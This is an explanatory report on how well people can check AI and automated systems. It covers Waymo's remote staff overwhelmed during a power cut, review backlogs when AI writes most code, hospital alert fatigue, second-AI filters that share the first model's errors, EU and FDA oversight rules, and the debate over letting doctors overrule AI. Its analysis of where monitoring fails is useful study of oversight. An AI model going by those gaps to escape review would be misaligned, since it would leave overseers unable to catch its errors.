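In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software correction had worked, because most of the school bus incidents under review happened after Waymo had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026. A software correction can fall short when a person gives the car the wrong answer, as happened in Austin in January after the car had stopped as it should.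 It isn't clear how many of the other incidents involved remote staff.

A review can also lead a company to restrict where its cars drive until it has a fix. After the problem with flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA reports that Waymo also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. These limits protect passengers even if the software still can't recognise the danger, but a company can impose them only after someone has noticed the problem.

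### The safe stop

A car also needs a fallback for when the software can't proceed and no help arrives. Interiano explains that if Aurora's staff don't answer a request, the lorry should still be able to reach safety, for example by pulling off the freeway. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox describe similar fallbacks for a lost connection. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition.

Remote assistance can be slow because the car can stop somewhere safe and wait. An agent can then take a minute to understand the scene, or the company can send someone to collect the car.

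But finding a safe place to stop can be difficult. Markey's office objects that the companies assume their cars can leave the road without human guidance. A car that stops in a lane of a fast road to avoid a crash could cause one instead. Waymo has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

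### When hundreds of cars stop and ask

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go.

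Waymo (2026) explained the failure in a filing to California's transport regulator. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at the junctions for a reply and added to the congestion. Shortly before 6 pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though Waymo notes that some were due to ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to move it. Emergency workers moved two of the cars.

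Each car was being cautious, but together they blocked streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were in each other's way, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. This is hard if staff handle each car's request separately.

A shared pool of agents works well when cars need help at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives every car there information it might otherwise have to request from an agent.

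## What happens when AI produces more than staff can check?

Waymo's remote staff fell behind one evening when a power cut led hundreds of cars to send requests at once. In other organisations, staff can fall behind every day because the AI produces more than they can check.

Review capacity is the number of outputs available staff can properly check in a given time. Suppose an insurance company's AI assesses 10,000 claims a day, and a person needs three minutes to check each assessment. Checking them all takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. The company has 40 reviewers, who can check 6,400 assessments a day. It could leave the other 3,600 in a queue, which would reach 72,000 after 20 working days, more than 11 days' work for the whole team. It could have reviewers spend just under two minutes on each check, or it could let 3,600 assessments a day take effect unread.

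Managers will notice a growing queue because customers complain. Shorter checks are much harder to notice, because every assessment still carries a reviewer's signature.

If the AI is wrong on 2% of claims, the day's work contains 200 errors. Reviewers who catch half the errors in the claims they check properly would catch 64 by checking 6,400 claims. Hurrying through all 10,000 would be better only if they still caught more than 32% of the errors. That might be realistic for an error that stands out, such as a payment with an extra zero, but not for one they can find only by opening the policy.

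A team also needs more staff than the average day requires. If claims reach a single reviewer at random times, a standard formula gives the average wait as the checking time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time she is busy. With three-minute checks, a claim waits 12 minutes on average if she is busy 80% of the time, and 57 minutes if she is busy 95%. A large team with a shared queue has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as the team approaches full capacity.

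Bara argues that teams often cause this shortage themselves by committing to deadlines based on how fast the AI can produce work. The backlog of checking then uses up the time they saved.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

An organisation can save checking time by having software pick out the cases that need attention, but if those cases are rare, staff may get many false alerts.

Suppose a bank's security software screens 100,000 log-ins, of which 100 (1 in 1,000) come from intruders. It has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, like the AI in the first worked example. It flags 90 of the intruders, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate log-ins. About one alert in 57 is real, a positive predictive value of under 2%. Checking all the alerts at three minutes each takes 254 hours, or nearly three hours for each intruder found.

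A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because 98% of the alerts would be false even if it flagged all 100 intruders. The specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9% for half of the alerts to be real.

Most of the bank's alerts are false, as are most of the nurses' sepsis alerts, so its analysts have good reason to get into the habit of dismissing them. An analyst who handles 50 alerts a shift sees no real ones on about four shifts in ten. If she dismisses a real one, she may not find out for months, because a careful intruder does nothing obvious. An attacker who understands this could set off harmless alerts before the real attack.

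Staff can get so many alerts that they respond slowly or not at all, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* cautions that the concept is still poorly understood. Researchers have mostly inferred it from how often staff override alerts and how long they take to respond, but either can have other causes.

### Alarms and drug warnings in hospitals

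Much of the hospital evidence comes from simple alarms that don't use AI, such as the one a bedside monitor sounds when a patient's blood oxygen falls below a set level.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish emergency departments over two months. At the two larger departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average, or 17 to 18 times an hour for each nurse. About 85% were technical alarms from problems such as a loose sensor, and one nurse compared the effect to the boy who cried wolf.

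Staff still reacted quickly to the most serious alarms. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for the most serious kind and 132 seconds for less serious ones. Both times rose when there were more alarms. The researchers estimated that 250 extra alarms an hour, roughly the difference between early morning and afternoon, would add about 2 seconds for the most serious alarms and 52 seconds for the less serious ones. So when the department is busy, staff seem to keep up with the most serious alarms by letting the others wait longer. The study did not measure how many alarms were false or whether the delays harmed anyone.

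In intensive care, fewer than 23% of alarms require any action, according to research cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. Many alarms also stop by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms at a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Delaying each alarm by 30 seconds would have prevented nearly all of these short alarms, but staff would also have learned of every lasting problem 30 seconds later.

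Prescribing software alerts doctors to drugs that may be dangerous together. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 warnings of "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but when pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. About half of the warnings concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner.

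Even so, if the 3.2% applied to all of the nearly 34,000 overrides, about 1,100 of them would have needed a change, so prescribers can be right to override most warnings and still make many mistakes. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate. An override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how carefully staff read their alerts.

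### Habit or overload?

If people gradually learn to dismiss alerts, they should respond well to a new one at first and then less and less. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues looked for this pattern among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, 2017). The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for things like vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted about one in five.

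Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. But in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. So habit may affect responses to some alerts and not others.

The number of reminders per visit had a clearer effect. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. The number of patients they saw in a year made no difference.

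If the extra reminders cause this drop, adding one can reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, her acceptance rate falls to 14%, and she acts on 0.56. But the study compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders. It adjusted for how ill their patients were, but the clinicians may have differed in other ways.

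More than a quarter of the reminders repeated one the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Removing some of these repeats would be an obvious first step.

### Sepsis alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model described earlier has a successor. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025.

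The researchers set the alert threshold at each health system so that the software flagged 60% of patients with sepsis before they met the criteria for it. Of the patients it flagged, 13% to 26% turned out to have sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model when it was set to catch the same share of sepsis patients.

These figures count each patient once, but the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap between per-patient and per-alert figures at three hospitals around Boston. About 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only 4% of individual alerts were correct,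 or 24 false alerts for every true one.

Many hospitals let staff mute a patient's alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones would still be false. Muting can also silence a true alert. If a nurse mutes a patient's alerts from 8 am to 4 pm after a false one, and he starts to develop sepsis at noon, she gets no warning.

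Tuttle and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the software distinguished patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. With an eight-hour mute, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They used a version not adjusted for the local hospitals, so a tuned version would probably do better.

Staff ignore many sepsis alerts, often for sensible reasons. At one major health system, they acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's software in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment or interrupted urgent work. They also dismissed alerts about patients whom colleagues were already evaluating for sepsis, because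 they learned nothing new from them.

An alert that is right only once in 25 times can be worth having if someone has time to check it. Checking 25 alerts at two minutes each takes 50 minutes, which is little time to spend to catch a life-threatening illness a few hours early. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme called Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the software's output and decides when to involve others. Patients received antibiotics sooner after it began. The false alerts go to someone whose job includes sorting them, so they don't interrupt every doctor on the ward, although the software is no more accurate than before.

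There is also some randomised evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care.

### Code review at one software company

Programmers submit changes to a shared program as pull requests. Colleagues can comment on each request and ask for corrections before someone merges it into the program. AI tools now write many of these changes, so programmers can submit far more of them.

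*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Active developers went from 21 pull requests a month each to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so each reviewer's workload increased by even more.

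The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
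| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Approvals without comments nearly tripled, and the records can't show how many of those reviewers read the code. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar ones by the same developer in the same month.

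AI reviewers filled much of the gap. They covered 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% by the end.

### Did less human review make the code worse?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers merged 91% of pull requests before the change and 85% after it, which the researchers call essentially flat. A stable merge rate is weak evidence that quality held up, though, because a lenient reviewer also merges bad code.

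Reverts are better evidence. To revert a change is to undo it after it has gone into the program, usually because it caused a problem. The share of changes that were reverted fell slightly, when it should have risen if reviewers had let through many more serious errors. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

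The lost human reviews may have caught few serious errors, or the AI reviewers may have caught those errors instead. Newer models may also write better code. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The company's conditions were also unusually favourable, because it had many new projects and no limit on developers' AI spending.

Some problems would not show up as reverts. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when someone has to change it. Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old bugs or new ones written by AI.

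Other projects show a less uniform decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them, which suggests a few prolific contributors account for most of the gap. Among "fleet operators", the group with the least review, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though it fell only to 40% in projects active throughout.

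*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Reviewers approved changes from developers with little responsibility for the code faster, and scrutinized them less, than changes from core members, even though one would expect reviewers to trust core members' work more.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

A company with too few reviewers can have a second AI read everything and pass on only the outputs that look wrong. Suppose the insurance company does this with its 10,000 daily claims, of which the first AI assesses 200 wrongly. The second AI flags 5% of the right assessments and 90% of the wrong ones, unless it makes the same mistake as the first. The table compares a second AI whose errors are unrelated to the first AI's with one that makes the same mistake on half of the 200 and so never flags those. The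 40 reviewers still catch half of the errors they see, and for simplicity they don't change any right assessments.

| | Unrelated errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 670 | 580 |
| Hours needed to check them | 34 | 29 |
| Wrong assessments not flagged | 20 | 110 |
| Errors caught if staff read only flagged claims | 90 | 45 |
| Errors caught if staff then read other claims until their shifts end | 96 | 79 |

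Without the filter, the reviewers caught 64 errors a day. Either filter cuts the necessary checking from 500 hours to about 30, which four or five people could manage. But if the company keeps only those people and half of the errors are shared, it catches only 45 errors a day. If it keeps all 40 reviewers and they use the time saved to check unflagged claims, it catches more errors than before in both cases.

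The company can't easily tell from its daily figures which kind of filter it has. The worse filter, which makes the same errors as the first AI, raises fewer flags, so the queue is shorter and the first AI might even seem to have improved.

In practice, reviewers would also change some correct assessments to wrong ones. This is a reason to filter, because reviewers would then see far fewer correct assessments.

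Two models are likely to share errors if they learned from much the same text. The traffic-light warning described earlier has the same weakness. Choosing a model from another developer may help somewhat, but a check that uses different evidence should help more. For example, a program can compare each payment with the limit in the policy, and a software company can run the code to see if it works. These checks don't depend on another model's judgment, although an AI that misunderstood the task could repeat the mistake in any tests it writes.

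There is little direct evidence on how many errors AI reviewers catch. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer, which comments on pull requests. At any given moment, an open pull request was about 4% more likely to merge if Copilot had reviewed it, but 21.5% less likely to merge if a bot had written it and Copilot had reviewed it. Either the bots wrote worse code or people were more wary of it, so Copilot's review alone did not decide whether people merged the code. These figures measure how readily people merged code, so they don't show whether Copilot found the mistakes.

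Breast screening offers stronger evidence that AI can decide how much human attention each case gets, because the MASAI researchers followed up even women with low scores. A company that filters its AI's output needs a similar check, such as having people review a random sample of what the filter passes. If the insurance company's reviewers read 500 unflagged claims, they would find about one wrong assessment with the better filter and about six with the worse one.

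## What do laws and regulators expect of the human checker?

The law may prevent an organisation from checking less of its AI's output, even if it can't keep up. The European Union's AI Act requires competent people to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk. In the United States, some medical software is exempt from the rules for medical devices if clinicians can independently check its advice. American medical regulators and doctors' groups disagree about who should be responsible for errors that the checker misses.

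### What an overseer in the EU must be able to do

The Act's high-risk category covers some AI used in education, employment and policing, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what an overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column suggests what this could mean for the radiologist who checks chest X-rays.

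| The overseer must be able to | For the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions | Noticing that it has started to mark nearly every image |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembering that a mark tempts her to look for reasons to agree |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a flag on a low-risk patient is probably a false alarm |
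| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Reporting a marked spot as harmless |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switching the software off and reading without it |

The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so the details can vary with the system and its risks. A stop button matters most for a human on the loop, because the system acts without waiting for approval.

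The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, such as face recognition cameras. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would accept half of the false matches, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only a quarter. But they will also reject more true matches. If each rejects 5% of those, together they reject almost 10%. A false match in policing, migration, border control or asylum could lead to an arrest or a deportation, but the two-person rule doesn't apply in these areas if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

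### What the organisation must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

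These two articles are clear about the checker's authority to overrule the AI, but vaguer about the other conditions for a real check. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per overseer. A court could read such limits into the words "effectively overseen" and "necessary support", but Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. Neither article expressly requires evidence that doesn't come from the AI, or a count of how many wrong answers the overseers catch. It isn't clear whether a hospital would break the law if it trained its radiologists well and let them overrule the software, but gave them only 20 seconds per image.

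The duties also don't apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards body time to publish standards on how providers can comply. A SAIG timeline written shortly before the change became law puts medical devices in the later group, so a Swedish hospital that reads mammograms with AI would probably have until August 2028.

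One related duty already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

### When American law relies on the clinician

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, explains the exemption in guidance it reissued in January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A program has to meet four conditions:

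1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and isn't meant to replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

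A program that fails any of these conditions remains a medical device under the FDA's oversight, though hospitals can still use it. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, no matter how well a radiologist can check it.

Under the fourth condition, the clinician's check partly replaces the regulator's. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language how the program works, what data it relies on and how it performed in studies. The program should also show the clinician when patient information is missing. In one of the agency's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guideline it uses and shows how the patient's details match the criteria, so a doctor can follow each step.

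The same kind of check is hard to do with a language model, because a citation to a guideline doesn't show how the model reached its answer. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the guidance doesn't address, although the guidance mentions AI as one method a program may use.

### Urgent decisions

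The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that this lack of time also makes automation bias worse in urgent situations.

The guidance gives pairs of similar programs that it treats differently:

| FDA doesn't plan to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
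|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of events such as a heart attack | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for long-lasting low back pain | Recommends care for sudden back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

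(The programs on the left may give a single recommendation, which strictly breaks the third condition. The FDA tolerates this if only one option is clinically appropriate.)

By the same reasoning, software that warns of sepsis a few hours ahead would probably count as a device. It is less clear whether software that makes predictions about the next week would. Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

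A clinician can also be short of time when the patient isn't in danger. Another of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor the full reports of the studies behind its ranking. The program passes because the patient can wait a few days for a decision. But a doctor with 20 patients to see that day may never open the reports. The FDA assumes that the intended user will have "sufficient time and training", and its condition depends on what the software is meant to let clinicians do, whether or not they do it. So the guidance addresses urgent decisions, but does little about clinicians being too busy to review the software's recommendations.

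### Who answers for a missed error?

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, adopted a policy in April 2024 that holds physicians responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. Under the policy, doctors should be ready to explain why they followed an AI's advice, and should document their reasons if they departed from it. The policy is non-binding guidance for the boards. Doctors could find it easier to agree with the AI than to document a disagreement.

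The American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of doctors, wants to shift some of the responsibility away from physicians. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that AMA delegates adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 to press for laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Vesti.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of American reporting, adds that the AMA would extend liability to institutions that require their staff to use AI.

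Other groups that represent healthcare providers have similarly told the FDA that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The argument is reasonable, though these groups have an obvious interest in who pays.

Making vendors liable for defective products leaves a common case unsettled. An AI that is 98% accurate gives 20 wrong answers in every 1,000, and it may still be working as its maker promised. If a doctor accepts one of those wrong answers, the product isn't necessarily defective, so she could still be held responsible. An AMA framework from October 2026 offers a better basis for deciding such cases. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American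 Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

The proposed protection for doctors who decline AI advice could make their checking better or worse. Without it, a doctor may accept an answer she believes is wrong because following the AI feels safer in court. But if the law protects her only when she rejects advice, she has a reason to reject too much. With a very accurate AI, that could harm more patients than it helps. The kidney specialists with GPT-5 already lost most of the possible benefit by keeping their own wrong answers. A law that judged both choices by the same standard would not push doctors toward either one.

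### Can oversight make a flawed system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. He thinks these policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check helps to legitimise systems that governments should not be using.

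Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy software that wrongly refuses 1,000 of every 10,000 valid claims. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker will review every refusal. If the caseworkers catch 90% of the errors, 100 people are wrongly denied benefits, which the agency may consider tolerable. If they catch only 30%, 700 people are denied. The agency might not buy the software without the promised review.

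Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. He was writing about governments, but his argument also applies to medical software. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA would judge risk partly by how independently a device acts, and would treat a continuously supervised device differently from one that acts alone. Supervision justifies treating a device as less risky only if the supervisor catches its errors.

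Human oversight can catch some kinds of error and miss others. The doctors who edited AI-drafted discharge papers, for instance, removed most of the unsupported statements but missed most of the wrong abbreviations. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in objecting that Article 14 relies on oversight when there is no evidence that it works. Green's demand for evidence about the particular use is more convincing than a general claim that oversight fails, because success with one kind of error is weak evidence of success with another.

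### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system has an accident, the blame can fall on the nearest human, such as the checker, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

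One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them hides how automation had shaped the situation they faced.

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, as Elish's argument would predict. But a person who takes the blame for a system's failure can also be partly at fault, and this operator had looked away from the road.

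A radiologist who signs hundreds of AI-assisted reports a day could be in a similar position. If she had time to look properly and ignored a visible tumour, it makes sense to hold her responsible. But if her employer allowed her 20 seconds per image, punishing only her would leave the next radiologist just as likely to miss a tumour.

### Can the law correct automation bias?

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines whether naming the bias is likely to help. Making overseers aware of the bias is much easier than preventing it, and planted errors misled even physicians who had trained to use AI.

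Awareness of automation bias is also difficult to enforce. If a radiologist accepts a wrong answer from an AI, a regulator could check whether she had read a warning about the bias, but could hardly prove that she had forgotten it at that moment. The regulator also couldn't tell from one case whether she was biased or had reasonably trusted an AI that is nearly always right, although a test with planted errors could distinguish the two.

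Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. It places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, but the deployer controls many of the causes. A software company can show a warning on the screen, but it can't reduce a hospital's workload or change a target that rewards fast approvals. Article 26, which covers deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

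They question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They also propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on the bias and hold both providers and deployers to account. There is time to do this because the standards are still in preparation. A standard could, for example, set a minimum catch rate for planted errors, which regulators could measure.

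### The case for a responsible person

Even an imperfect checker can be worth having for legal reasons. If nobody signs the report, a harmed patient may have to work out whether the hospital, the software company or the supplier of the underlying model caused the mistake, and each can blame the others. A doctor who signs has a licence she can lose and usually insurance that can pay compensation. Her signature gives the patient a specific person to pursue first, though it doesn't prove that she caused the harm.

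A person can also hear an appeal. If software rejects a job applicant because of a two-year gap in her work history, she can tell a recruiter that she was caring for her father, information that wasn't available to the software. EU data protection law already gives people affected by certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A reviewer hearing an appeal doesn't have to catch every error in advance, since the applicant points out the problem. But an appeal comes too late for a patient who has already had the wrong operation, and people can't appeal an error they don't know about.

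Legal responsibility could also encourage organisations to employ enough checkers. The insurance company in the earlier example had 40 reviewers but needed 63 to check every claim properly. With 23 more, it would catch 36 more errors a day, or 9,000 in a year of 250 working days. At €50,000 a year each, the extra reviewers would cost €1.15 million, so hiring them would save money if missed errors cost the company more than about €128 each on average. If only one missed error in ten led to a successful complaint, and the others cost nothing, each successful complaint would have to cost more than about €1,280.

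This incentive works only if the company pays. If the reviewer who approved the claim takes the blame instead, the company saves the €1.15 million and has little reason to hire anyone.

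## If checking every output fails, where should people stand?

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay arguing that doctors who correct an AI will soon make some kinds of care worse. It was written by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal. The Khoslas have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Neal is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and that Vinod has investments in Curai and OpenAI.

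### The argument in JAMA

The essay claims that AI already matches or beats physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. It argues that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, letting physicians overrule the AI lowers performance. The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

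For the second claim, they rely on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes what seems to be the same review. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians without it, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

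In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. By the team-accuracy formula, a doctor who catches the AI's one error in 1,000 answers still makes the results worse if she also changes two right answers to wrong ones. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment rejected about one in five of the correct suggestions.

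The arithmetic is correct for a doctor who may overrule the AI on anything. But if she overruled it only when she had information it lacked, such as an allergy missing from the record, she could improve on the decisions of even a very accurate AI.

The first claim has weaker support. In one study the essay cites, physicians judged Google's AMIE, a conversational system, better than human doctors at taking a medical history (85% favourable ratings against 50%), but the 159 consultations were simulated. In another, a Microsoft system made the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases. Those physicians couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do at work.

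The paper also compares medicine with chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But a chess program has the full position on the board, and everyone agrees on who has won. A medical AI may have no record that the patient has stopped taking her tablets, and two patients with the same disease may want different treatments.

### The replies

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that many of the studies are unblinded simulations and that some don't support the essay's thesis, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast is about the next four years. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but a hospital deciding what to do now needs evidence about current systems. The essay's authors accept that few studies have taken place in real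 clinics. Emanuel partly blames the lack of rules about liability and payment, which makes such studies hard to run.

In a reply that appears in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a study of 461 visits by real patients. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment, then a physician saw the patient. The physicians had access to the AI's advice, but their recommendations were worse than the AI's.

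Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. The physician and the AI differed in 199 cases, and in 111 of these at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The worse recommendation came from the physician 71 times and from the AI 40 times. The AI therefore did better overall, but someone who always picked the better recommendation would have outperformed both. The researchers concluded only that a good AI tool could improve doctors' decisions about common complaints.

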